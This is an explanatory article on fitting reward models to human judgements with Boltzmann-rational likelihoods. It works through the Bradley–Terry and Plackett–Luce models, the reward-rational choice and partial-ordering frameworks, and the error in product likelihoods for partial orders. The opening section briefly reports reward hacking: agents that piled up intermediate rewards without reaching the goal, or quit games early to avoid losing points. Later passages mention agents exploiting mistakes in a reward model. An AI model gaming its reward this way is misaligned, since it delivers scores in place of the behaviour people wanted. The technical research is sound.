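# Fitting reward models to human rankings with Boltzmann-rational likelihoods

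## What the model assumes about a human judgement

A reward model is a function with adjustable parameters that assigns a numerical score to a piece of behaviour. Developers fit it to human judgements of which behaviour is better, then train an AI system to produce behaviour that scores well. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used to turn large language models into chat assistants. Early work with deep networks used Atari games and simulated robots.

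Human judgements are noisy. The same person may prefer one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and two people often disagree, so no set of numbers will agree with every verdict. The standard remedy is to treat each judgement as a random choice that leans towards the better option, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference between the two rewards. A person who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. (The name comes from a distribution of the same form in statistical physics.)

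### Why the reward comes from judgements

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Someone must first write the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that did this, including some that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

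People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify or perform. Demonstrations help only where someone can do the task well, which is difficult with, say, a robot that has many joints and a body unlike ours. Scoring all of the agent's behaviour by hand is impractical, since training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a small number of human judgements, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to score everything else. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. The experiments with real people needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning.

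Kaufmann and colleagues list the practical advantages of keeping the reward model separate from the agent. Developers can fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own, and the agent can keep training on behaviour that nobody has labelled. The drawback is that mistakes in the judgements can end up in the reward, and an agent may learn to exploit them. It therefore matters a good deal how the fitting procedure models mistakes.

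### From a choice between two to a full ranking

An item is anything that a person ranks, such as a trajectory (a full run of behaviour), a fragment of one, or a language model's response. The reward model gives each item x a number r(x), called its reward. The data contain only human judgements, not rewards, so the fitting procedure needs a formula for the probability of each judgement given the rewards.

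Take three items a, b and c with rewards 2, 1 and 0. For a choice between two items, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(a over b) = exp(β·r(a)) / [exp(β·r(a)) + exp(β·r(b))]

where β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person picks the better item. With β = 1 the exponentials for a, b and c are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. So a beats b with probability 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. The gap between b and c is also 1, so b beats c with the same probability, and a beats c with probability 0.88.

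The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the collected judgements, as a function of the model's parameters. Suppose a labeller compares all three pairs and prefers a to b, b to c and a to c. If the judgements are independent once the rewards are fixed, their probabilities multiply, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c have a likelihood of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.47. Three equal rewards would have a likelihood of 0.125, and the reversed rewards 0, 1 and 2 would have a likelihood of less than 0.01. Fitting a reward model means searching for parameters that make the likelihood high.

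Luce's rule extends the choice to a set S of any size. Each item's exponential becomes its share of the total:

P(x from S) = exp(β·r(x)) / [sum of exp(β·r(y)) over every y in S]

In the example the total is 11.11, so a person shown all three picks a with probability 0.67, b with 0.24 and c with 0.09. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which S has two members. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same rule to many kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off.

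A ranking is a series of such choices. In the Plackett–Luce model, the labeller picks the best item from the whole set, removes it, then picks the best of what remains, until none are left. The ranking a, b, c therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The next most likely order is b, a, c at 0.22, and the exact reverse, c, b, a, has a probability of about one in forty. The probabilities of the three orders that place a above b add up to 0.73, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that a is preferred to b. Rankings and comparisons can therefore be used together to fit the same rewards.

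A ranking still differs from three independent comparisons, because it cannot contain a cycle. Independent comparisons can form one, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, and with these rewards they would do so 13% of the time. The order in which the labeller works also matters. Plackett–Luce models a labeller who works from the top, and it gives the order b, a, c a probability of 0.22. If the labeller instead starts at the bottom and repeatedly throws out the worst item, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β·r), the probability of that order is 0.18.

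### What the rewards and β mean

Divide the probability of choosing a by the probability of choosing b, and take the logarithm. The denominators cancel, and what remains is

log-odds of a over b = β · (r(a) − r(b))

The predicted probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. A reward of 2 therefore isn't "twice as good" as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 isn't neutral. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent. They compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points likewise estimates the chance that one beats the other. At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 is about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

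The coefficient β multiplies the log-odds, so a one-unit gap in reward gives odds of 2.72 to 1 at β = 1 and the square of that, 7.39 to 1, at β = 2. At β = 0 the rewards have no influence and every order is equally likely, so the ranking a, b, c has probability one in six, or 0.17. Its probability is 0.49 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the person never errs, and each judgement becomes a hard constraint that the chosen item has at least as much reward as every alternative. Real data will often contain a cycle or a reversal, and then only equal rewards for the items involved can meet all the constraints, whereas a finite β allows for some judgements being mistakes. Negative values describe someone who tends to choose the worse item.

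Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right value of β is empty until the reward scale is fixed. Christiano and colleagues therefore leave β out of their formula, which in effect sets it to 1, and training determines the scale of the network's outputs. β is needed again when several kinds of feedback inform one reward function, since a careful ranking and a hurried click needn't be equally reliable. Jeon and colleagues give each piece of feedback its own β. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, use one value for all feedback of the same type from the same source, such as two comparisons by the same person. The ratios between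 the coefficients are then informative, but their overall size still depends on the reward scale.

Carelessness, differences that are hard to see and honest disagreement between labellers all lower β, and the formula does not separate them. Under the formula, errors are most common in near-ties and become rarer as the gap grows. With β = 1, a labeller picks the worse item about once in 150 judgements at a gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people have a constant chance of slipping however obvious the answer, so they modelled 10% of responses as coin flips. This caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95% and lowers a's probability of beating b from 0.73 to 0.71. The adjustment has little effect on close pairs but matters when the gap is large, because without it a single misclick would be overwhelming evidence against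 such a gap.

### Where the rule came from

The model's components predate their use in machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare objects through noisy internal impressions, and in 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula to rate players in tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. R. Duncan Luce derived the rule for larger sets from an axiom about choice in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, and Robin Plackett's 1975 paper *The Analysis of Permutations* presented the ranking model now called Plackett–Luce. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the pairwise version to deep reinforcement learning, using a neural network instead of a table of scores.

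### Why an exponential

Luce's argument rests on the assumption that the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on offer. A person who picks a over b at 2.72 to 1 when shown only those two must keep the same odds when c is added, as in the example (0.67 against 0.24). If every item also has some chance of being picked, it follows that each item has a positive weight and that people choose items in proportion to their weights.

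Writing the weight as the exponential of a reward assumes nothing new by itself, because any positive number is the exponential of something and the reward can be defined as the logarithm of the weight. It becomes an assumption when the reward is also used for something else. In Christiano and colleagues' model, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its time steps, and the agent then maximises that sum over long stretches of behaviour. The exponential rule then implies that a clip's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, which is a much stronger assumption than Luce's and doesn't follow from it.

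The independence assumption is least plausible when items resemble one another. Under Luce's rule, adding an exact copy of b to the set {a, b, c} lowers the probability of choosing a from 0.67 to 0.53, because the copy adds its own weight to the total. A person who sees the two copies as one option would still choose a with probability 0.67. Pitis gives an example for language models in which ten of eleven equally good responses are paraphrases of one another, and those ten together receive about 91% of the probability.

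Pitis's own derivation assumes that options already have values on a meaningful numerical scale, such as the scale that preferences between gambles define. It also assumes that better options are more likely to be chosen and that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their values. Let ψ(d) be the odds for a difference d. In a set of three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. In the running example, the equation is 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39. Pitis credits this step to Luce and to earlier work by Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick; the new part of the paper concerns the value an agent places on having a choice, which has no bearing on labelling. The axioms are also meant to guide the design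 of artificial agents. Applied to a human labeller, they become a fairly specific empirical hypothesis, because they require a gap of 1 to give the same odds at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

The proof needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies Pitis's independence condition, so, as Pitis notes, the condition does not force the exponential form in the pairwise comparisons typical of RLHF. Deriving that form from pairs alone requires the further assumption that odds multiply across pairs, which is Luce's product rule. The classical results cover data with every possible choice set or with every pair, but Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) observe in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that actual datasets usually contain neither. They provide a condition for the general case.

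A third derivation goes back to Thurstone. Suppose that each time a person looks at an item, they perceive its reward plus some random noise, and they pick whichever item seems best. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. If it instead follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, also called the double exponential), the choices obey Luce's rule exactly, and β is the inverse of the noise's scale. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977), the psychologist John Yellott proved that other noise distributions give the same predictions for pairs alone, but only the Gumbel does for pairs and triples together. He also showed that a milder assumption implies Gumbel noise. Suppose someone is offered coffee, tea or milk, and then k identical cups of each. If the chance that they choose coffee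 never depends on k, then within this family of models the noise must be Gumbel.

This account assumes that the noise is independent across items and has the same spread for each. Two near-identical responses would presumably share most of their noise, since a labeller who misjudges one will misjudge the other, so the problem with copies would reappear as a violation of the independence assumption.

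For pairwise data, the choice between normal and Gumbel noise hardly matters in practice. A table in Luce's 1959 book shows that the two models' predictions for pairs are almost identical. With its spread tuned to match, a normal model predicts that a beats b with probability 0.72 and beats c with probability 0.88, compared with 0.73 and 0.88 under Bradley–Terry. The models differ noticeably only at large gaps, where the normal model predicts even fewer errors, about one in 600 at a gap of 5. Bradley–Terry is therefore just a convenient choice among several suitable curves when fitting only pairwise comparisons, but fitting rankings or choices from larger sets really does depend on the independence assumption.

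The last derivation makes no claim about what goes on in the labeller's head. Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough instead of finding the best. They represent this by fixing the person's average reward at some shortfall ε below the maximum. Say that someone choosing among a, b and c gets 1.58 on average, a shortfall of 0.42. Many patterns of choice have that average. The person might pick a 79% of the time and c otherwise, or a 58% of the time and b otherwise. The principle of maximum entropy is to take the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows, so as not to smuggle in anything else, and the answer here is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is Luce's rule with β = 1. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. At a shortfall of 1 the choices are random and β is 0, and at 2, the largest possible value,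 the person always picks c. (The paper's formula for this largest value has its two terms the wrong way round; it should be the best reward minus the worst.)

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's satisficer takes an option that is good enough and has no reason to favour the best of the acceptable options, while a Boltzmann-rational chooser is always most likely to pick the best one. The derivation does show that the Boltzmann rule is a sensible default for a modeller who knows only a person's average performance.

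This account also ties β to one particular set of options. If the same person chooses only between a and b, and their average shortfall stays at 0.42, the matching β is 0.30 instead of 1. So if a labeller's average shortfall is constant, β has to change with the set. Using a single β for comparisons, larger choices and rankings means assuming that the noise stays constant instead, as in the Gumbel account.

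## Encoding feedback as choices or partial orders

Luce's rule needs a set of options and a reward for each one. A labeller who compares two clips sees both options, but a person who demonstrates a task or presses a robot's off switch isn't shown a set of options. A reward model also can't score a button press itself. So before writing a likelihood, a developer has to decide what the person was choosing between and what behaviour each option stands for.

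### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational choice (RRC), represents feedback using a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set contains the options the person had, whether stated or implicit. The grounding function maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. Luce's rule then gives the probability that the person chooses each option, with the reward of its trajectory in the exponent, or the average reward if the option maps to a distribution.

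Pairwise comparisons are easy to encode as choices. The choice set contains the two trajectories shown, each option represents itself, and the resulting likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model.

With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Doing nothing maps to the trajectory that the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch at time t maps to the same trajectory up to t, followed by the robot standing still for the remaining steps. This padding gives both trajectories the same length, so neither collects more reward just by lasting longer. If the current reward model gives the full trajectory a reward of 2 and the interrupted one a reward of 0, the probability of a press is 0.12 with β = 1. If the full trajectory had a reward of −2, the probability would be 0.88. A press is therefore evidence that continuing would have been worse than standing still.

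An option that doesn't pick out one trajectory maps to a distribution over trajectories. For example, the instruction "Avoid the rug" maps to a uniform distribution over all the trajectories that stay off the rug. The choice set contains the other instructions the person could have given.

For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have produced, and again each stands for itself. A choice from such a large set can be very informative. In a grid-world illustration by Jeon and colleagues, a comparison between two paths that both end at the goal provides no evidence about the goal, but a demonstration provides some because the alternatives include paths that never reach it. However, the developer has to guess the choice set and may guess wrong.

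### Why the demonstration's denominator is hard to compute

Written out, the probability of a demonstration d is

P(d) = exp(β·r(d)) / [sum of exp(β·r(x)) over every possible trajectory x]

Cliff Walking is a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The agent has four possible moves at each step, and an episode lasts 250 steps in the version that Brown and colleagues used, so there are 4²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, sequences of moves. The likelihood's denominator cannot be dropped, because a reward model could then raise the likelihood simply by giving every sequence a higher score.

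In a grid this small, a computer can avoid the problem if the reward is a sum over steps. The exponential of the reward is then a product, so the computer can work backwards from the last step and store one subtotal per square. With 48 squares, this takes about 48,000 small calculations. But the method requires a list of states. A simulated robot with continuous joint movements has infinitely many states and trajectories, so the sum becomes an integral, which generally has no formula when the reward is a neural network.

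Jeon and colleagues list the approximations that earlier researchers used. Some replaced the reward near the demonstration with a simpler curve whose integral they could compute. Others used importance sampling, which estimates the total from a weighted sample of trajectories. Sampling is difficult because a few trajectories with high rewards can make up most of the total, and random behaviour almost never produces them. The sampler must therefore already be good at the task, and what counts as good changes whenever the reward model does. It is also hard to create alternatives by altering a known trajectory. Brown and colleagues point out that feasible trajectories often occupy a small and unknown part of the space of observations, much as plausible three-dimensional scenes occupy a small part of the space of all images.

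Even a perfect calculation would leave a gap in the data. According to *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, unlimited near-optimal demonstrations still can't imply a total order over trajectories, whereas preferences can. Someone who only ever shows good behaviour provides no evidence about which of two bad trajectories is worse. (A strictly Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would show every trajectory once in a while, and the frequencies would eventually reveal the whole order, but with 10¹⁵⁰ trajectories this is of no practical use.)

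### Ordering only what exists in the data

Brown and colleagues avoid the large sum by ranking only items they have, which are trajectories from the agent's training, trajectories supplied by a person, and fragments of either. Their framework, reward-rational partial orderings (RRPO), turns feedback into partial orders over these items, where b < a means that a is better than b. The relations must be transitive, so c < b and b < a imply c < a, and they cannot form a cycle, but some pairs may be unranked. In the likelihood, each item is a Boltzmann-rational choice from the set containing that item and everything below it in the order.

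The items a, b and c again have rewards 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. A preference for a over b becomes the single relation b < a. A full ranking becomes c < b, b < a and c < a. The last relation is easy to forget because it follows from the other two, but without it, a would be compared only with b, and the ranking would have a probability of 0.53 instead of the Plackett–Luce value of 0.49. If the labeller only names a as the best of the three, the relations are b < a and c < a, with b and c unranked. The probability is then 0.67, the same as under Luce's rule.

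Positive demonstrations rank above every agent trajectory, including those produced later in training. If someone has ranked these demonstrations, the order includes that ranking; otherwise, it leaves them unranked relative to one another. Negative demonstrations, which show what not to do, rank below every agent trajectory. LEOPARD, the training algorithm that Brown and colleagues built on RRPO, puts all the demonstrations into one order and encodes each preference as a separate order.

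Suppose there are 100 agent trajectories, two positive demonstrations and one negative one. If the positive demonstrations are unranked, each is a choice from a set of 102 trajectories, containing itself, the agent's 100 and the negative demonstration. If the person prefers one positive demonstration to the other, the preferred one's set also includes the other, for a total of 103. Each agent trajectory is a choice from a set of two, made up of itself and the negative demonstration. This encoding replaces a sum of 10¹⁵⁰ terms with a sum of about a hundred.

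The drawback of this encoding is that what a demonstration can reveal depends on what the agent happens to have done. If all 100 agent trajectories reach the goal, the demonstration provides no evidence that reaching it matters. At the start of training, the contrast is usually too easy. Brown and colleagues note that demonstrations tend to look very different from agent behaviour, so a reward model can separate the two quickly. It can do so using any feature that distinguishes the demonstrator, including irrelevant ones.

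A simpler approach is to treat the demonstrations as a group, and Brown and colleagues examined two ways of doing so. One models a choice of any demonstration over the agent's trajectories, and the other compares the average rewards of the two groups. Both can assign a high likelihood to a reward model that ranks a demonstration too low. Suppose a person provides an excellent demonstration and a mediocre one, and the agent's only trajectory so far is worse than either. A reward model that gives them rewards of 5, −2 and 0 respectively ranks the mediocre demonstration below the agent's trajectory. The probability of choosing one of the demonstrations is still 0.99, and with group averages it is 0.82. RRPO models a separate choice for the mediocre demonstration, with a probability of only 0.12, so the mistake greatly reduces the likelihood. This matters if the agent can only learn the excellent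 behaviour by first learning the mediocre one, because a drop in reward at that first step would stop it from progressing.

### How different the two frameworks are

Brown and colleagues' claim that reward-rational choice cannot encode rankings or negative feedback seems too strong. Kaufmann and colleagues write that a grounding function for partial orders is easy to find, and they take the choice set for a ranking task to be the set of all possible rankings. They don't give the function, though, and the likelihood of each ranking would depend on it. For example, one could map each ranking of three items to a lottery that yields the top item with probability 1/2, the middle one with 1/3 and the last with 1/6. If a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0, this function makes the orders a, c, b and b, a, c equally likely at every β, while Plackett–Luce gives them probabilities of 0.18 and 0.22 at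 β = 1.

It is simpler to write a ranking as a series of RRC choices. RRPO does much the same, since every factor in its likelihood is the probability of a choice from a set of trajectories, each of which represents only itself. RRPO is probably best understood as a rule for deciding which choices to write down. The choice of framework matters little for comparisons and rankings, but for demonstrations it determines whether the likelihood can be computed.

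Jeon and colleagues and Brown and colleagues encode the main kinds of feedback as follows:

| Feedback | RRC: what the person chooses from | RRPO: order | Status of the RRPO encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a over b | a and b | b < a | Tested |
| Positive demonstration | All possible trajectories | Every agent trajectory < demonstration | Tested |
| Negative demonstration | None given | Demonstration < every agent trajectory | Tested |
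| Ranked demonstrations | None given | The ranking itself | Tested |
| Improved version of a trajectory | Original and improved version | Original < improved | Speculative |
| Off switch | Full trajectory and interrupted one | Full < interrupted | Speculative |
| Best segment of a trajectory | All segments of that length | Every other segment < chosen one | Speculative |
| Reward or punishment | Actual trajectory and the one the person expected | Every punished trajectory < every rewarded one | Speculative |
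| Proxy reward (a designer's imperfect formula) | Formulas the designer could have written, each mapped to the behaviour it produces | Agent trajectories in order of proxy score | Speculative |
| Physical correction | Possible pushes, each mapped to a smoothly altered trajectory | None given | Left out |
| Language | Possible instructions, each mapped to the trajectories that fit it | None given | Left out |
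| Initial state of the world | Possible states, each mapped to the human behaviour that could have led to it | None given | Left out |

Brown and colleagues ran their tests in simulation, generating the preferences from the Boltzmann formula and the demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. They describe the encodings for other feedback as speculative because they have not validated them empirically. For improvements, off switches and best segments, the formula is the same as in RRC, so the main open question is whether people behave as the formula predicts.

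The off-switch encoding is also hard to combine with ranking only observed trajectories. A switched-off robot never completes its trajectory, so the developer needs a simulator or a reliable copy of the robot's plan.

The encoding of reward and punishment looks the riskiest. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they expected of it, so they include the expected trajectory in their choice set. RRPO drops the expectation and ranks all rewarded trajectories above all punished ones. If a trainer praises a clumsy first attempt and later punishes a much better one because standards have risen, RRPO will rank the worse attempt higher. With proxy rewards, the risk is that the ranking will reproduce any loophole in the designer's formula.

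All three omissions involve trajectories that nobody has observed, such as all the ways of obeying an instruction or all the pasts that could have left a room tidy. A developer could still include some physical corrections by having the robot carry out the altered trajectory and then recording an improvement.

### Keeping conflicting answers apart

People disagree too often for all their preferences to fit into one order. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model project in which labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, even after screening. Brown and colleagues therefore make each preference a separate partial order, so that no single order contains a cycle or a direct contradiction.

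Suppose four people compare a with b and three prefer a. As separate orders, their answers fit best when a beats b with probability 0.75, which at β = 1 means a reward gap of 1.1. If the developer pooled the answers instead, the result would contain both b < a and a < b, so it would not be an order at all. It would also contain each relation only once, and applying the formula anyway would lead to equal rewards, as if the vote had been two against two. (For the same reason, an implementation should store the preferences as a list, in which identical answers can appear more than once.)

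Pooling people's preferences can do harm even when nobody disagrees. If one person prefers a to b and another prefers b to c, the combined order ranks a above c, a preference neither of them expressed.

RRPO, like RRC, assumes that separate orders are independent once the rewards are fixed, which lets a developer combine preferences with demonstrations even where they conflict. But if a labeller misreads one clip and then compares it with ten others, the model treats a single mistake as ten independent pieces of evidence. Labellers who can see each other's answers may also drift towards agreement, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as an anchoring effect. And Jeon and colleagues observe that when people can choose how to give feedback, the choice itself is informative. Someone who switches a robot off has decided that a correction wasn't the right response, and multiplying the separate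 probabilities ignores that.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) let annotators answer that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. They discarded the incomparable pairs but kept the ties, with half the weight on each clip winning. A strict partial order has no relation for "equally good", so RRPO represents a tie the same way as a missing answer. Adding two opposite orders, each with half the usual weight, would reproduce Ibarz and colleagues' treatment of ties, but the published version of RRPO doesn't include such weights.

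### When the order is wrong about the agent

Ranking demonstrations against the agent's behaviour saves labour because nobody has to look at the agent's trajectories, but it also leaves the resulting relations unchecked.

In Cliff Walking, each fall deducts 100 points and sends the agent back to the start, so an agent that falls repeatedly can easily do as badly as a negative demonstration. Brown and colleagues therefore split the order in two for this task, ranking positive demonstrations above agent trajectories and, separately, above negative demonstrations. This leaves agent trajectories and negative demonstrations unranked against each other.

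The same fault could be common outside simulations. Brown and colleagues made their negative demonstrations by training agents to get the lowest reward possible, so in most tasks it was reasonable to assume that other behaviour was better. That assumption is less safe when the negative demonstration is a person's failed attempt. Somebody who almost lands a spacecraft but tips over at the last moment has done far better than an untrained agent firing its engines at random, yet the standard encoding ranks the failed landing lower.

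The top of the order becomes wrong if the agent outperforms the demonstrator. Every new trajectory is still ranked below the demonstration, so false relations accumulate. If ten agent trajectories are each one unit better than the demonstration and β = 1, the true rewards give the demonstration's choice a probability of 0.035, while rewards that wrongly put it five units above all ten give 0.94. Fitting therefore lowers the rewards of the better behaviour and steers the agent back towards the demonstrator. Preferences can offset this only indirectly, because LEOPARD's labellers compare fragments of the agent's own trajectories, which can show that a new trajectory is better than an old one but not that it is better than the demonstration. Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from the best of several agents with access to the true reward, so their experiments probably did little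 to test the assumption that demonstrations are better than the agent's trajectories.

In Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations made performance worse in the driving game Enduro, which they attributed to a relatively poor expert. Enduro was the only game in which their trained agents were superhuman in every condition. In that comparison, the demonstrations acted on the agent directly, through a training term that favoured the expert's actions, and did not enter the reward model. The result shows that continued pressure towards a weaker demonstrator can harm performance, but it doesn't test the RRPO encoding.

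In other experiments, Ibarz and colleagues did use demonstrations to train the reward model, by automatically labelling clips from them as better than clips of the agent. The ordinary labels came from a simulated annotator that judged clips by the game's true reward. Ibarz and colleagues added 1,000 automatic labels to the 500 ordinary ones at the start, using only the agent's initial trajectories, so the agent's later improvements couldn't make new automatic labels false. In the game Private Eye, the automatic labels prevented the serious harm that preferences otherwise did.

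A developer using RRPO could likewise restrict the demonstration order to early agent trajectories, but including later ones is sometimes useful. If the agent discovers behaviour that scores well only because of a mistake in the reward model, ranking that behaviour below the demonstration helps to correct the mistake. The encoding alone can't distinguish this case from one where the agent really does outperform the demonstrator. A few human comparisons between the demonstration and the agent's latest trajectories could distinguish them. If people keep preferring the agent's trajectories, the demonstration no longer belongs at the top of the order.

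## Writing the likelihood of a partial order

Fitting a reward model to partial orders requires a probability for each order. Brown and colleagues use a product with one factor per item:

P(order) = product, over every item x, of exp(β·r(x)) / [exp(β·r(x)) + sum of exp(β·r(y)) over every y ranked below x]

Each factor is the probability of choosing an item x from its choice set, which consists of x and everything below it. An item with nothing below it is alone in its choice set, so its factor is 1. The joint probability of separate orders is the product of their probabilities.

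The formula takes little computation, but for many partial orders it doesn't give the Plackett–Luce probability, and the difference can distort the fitted rewards.

### The exact probability

Plackett–Luce assigns probabilities only to full rankings. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extend it to partial orders by treating each one as an incomplete report of a full ranking the labeller has in mind. The exact probability of a partial order is then the sum of the probabilities of its linear extensions, which are the full rankings that agree with it.

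Let a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0 again, with β = 1, and suppose a labeller says only that c is the worst. This partial order contains c < a and c < b and leaves a and b unranked. Its linear extensions are (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), with probabilities 0.486 and 0.216, so its exact probability is 0.702. The RRPO formula gives 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.644.

The exact version also assumes that the labeller's choice of what to report doesn't depend on the ranking. Zhao and Xia draw the full ranking and then decide at random which part of it to reveal. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, fix the shape of the partial order in advance and let the person fill in the items. Someone who skips a pair because the two items look equally good breaks this assumption, since the missing comparison is then evidence of a small difference in reward. Khetan and Oh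 leave that case to future research.

The number of terms in the sum also grows very quickly. Ten items with no relations between them can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and twenty in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The earlier example had two unranked positive demonstrations, 100 agent trajectories and one negative demonstration. The positive demonstrations can come in either order and the agent trajectories in any order, so there are 2 × 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, linear extensions, which is more than the 10¹⁵⁰ action sequences that the encoding was meant to avoid. Even when each person names only the item in position p of their ranking and the items above it, Khetan and Oh count (p − 1)! terms per person.

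Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders from Random Linear Extensions*, met the same obstacle when they reconstructed the social hierarchy of medieval bishops from the order in which clerks listed them as witnesses. Their likelihood requires counting linear extensions, and they report that the computation doesn't scale to lists of more than about 20 names. If the hierarchy is restricted to simpler shapes, such as ranked groups with no order inside each group, computation time grows only linearly with the length of the list. But their model comparisons generally favoured the unrestricted version.

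### When the product is exact

The RRPO product equals the Plackett–Luce likelihood whenever any two items' choice sets are either nested (one contains the other) or disjoint (they share no items). This condition covers more cases than the one Brown and colleagues give, which is that the order "can be viewed as a total ordering embedded in some larger set".

The proof uses another way of generating a Plackett–Luce ranking, which Khetan and Oh describe. Give each item a random arrival time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/w, where w = exp(β·r) is the item's weight, and rank the items in order of arrival. Better items tend to arrive earlier. Independent exponential times have two convenient properties:

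- The probability that x arrives first in a set is x's share of the set's total weight, which is Luce's rule.
- The time of the first arrival provides no information about which item it was.

A partial order holds exactly when every item arrives first in its own choice set. By Luce's rule, each of these events has probability equal to its RRPO factor, so the product of the factors is the exact probability of the partial order if the events are independent.

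We can show that they are by induction, from the bottom of the order up. If all choice sets are nested or disjoint, the items below any item x fall into disjoint groups, each of which is the choice set of its top item. Suppose the events inside each group are independent of one another and of the time of that group's first arrival. Whether x arrives first depends only on x's own time and the groups' first arrival times, so it is independent of the events inside the groups. By the second property, it is also independent of the time of the first arrival in x's choice set. The assumption therefore holds for x's choice set too. It holds trivially for an item with nothing below it, so it holds at every level. Any separate groups left at the top have no items in common, so they are independent.

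For example, suppose a is above the other four items, b is above d, and c is above e. This is not a total order, but its choice sets are all nested or disjoint. If the five rewards are equal, the product is 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/20. Counting gives the same answer, because 6 of the 120 possible rankings agree with the order.

The condition covers the most common kinds of feedback: pairwise comparisons, full rankings, a single best choice from a set, and a ranked list of favourites with the rest left unordered. Zhao and Xia give the same closed-form probabilities for these cases. Positive demonstrations also meet the condition if the person has fully ranked them and the agent trajectories below them are not ranked against each other, because each demonstration's choice set then contains the next one's.

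Two positive demonstrations with no ranking between them do not qualify. Both choice sets contain all the agent trajectories, but neither contains the other demonstration, so the sets overlap without being nested. A negative demonstration ranked below two or more unranked agent trajectories fails for the same reason, since it belongs to every agent trajectory's choice set.

### How far off it can be

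The worst-of-three order is the smallest case in which multiplying pairwise probabilities fails. The events that a beats c and that b beats c are not independent. If a has beaten c, then c probably arrived late, so b is more likely to have beaten it too. The probability that b beats c is 0.73 on its own but 0.80 given that a has beaten c, so the product of the two separate probabilities is too low.

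With equal rewards, the exact probability is 1/3 by symmetry, and RRPO gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The labeller has to name one of the three items as worst, so the probabilities of the three possible answers should add up to 1. Under RRPO they add up to 3/4 when the rewards are equal and to 0.87 when the rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

For two unranked items above a common set, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let W be the common set's total weight, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two items. Adding up the linear extensions gives

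exact probability = RRPO probability × [1 + W / (w₁ + w₂ + W)]

In the worst-of-three example, the correction factor is 1 + 1/11.11 = 1.09, which raises 0.644 to 0.702. The factor is always less than 2, and it approaches 1 as the rewards of the upper items rise relative to the rest. For two unranked positive demonstrations, RRPO is therefore off by less than a factor of two, and it is nearly exact once the reward model has learned to score the demonstrations highly.

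Negative demonstrations are a much worse case. Suppose that one negative demonstration ranks below 100 agent trajectories, which all have the same reward, and let w be the exponential of the reward gap. A Plackett–Luce labeller ranks from the top down, so when k agent trajectories are left, it picks one of them over the demonstration with probability kw/(kw + 1). The exact probability is the product of these terms for k from 100 down to 1. The RRPO product is (w/(w + 1))^100, as if every choice were between the demonstration and a single agent trajectory.

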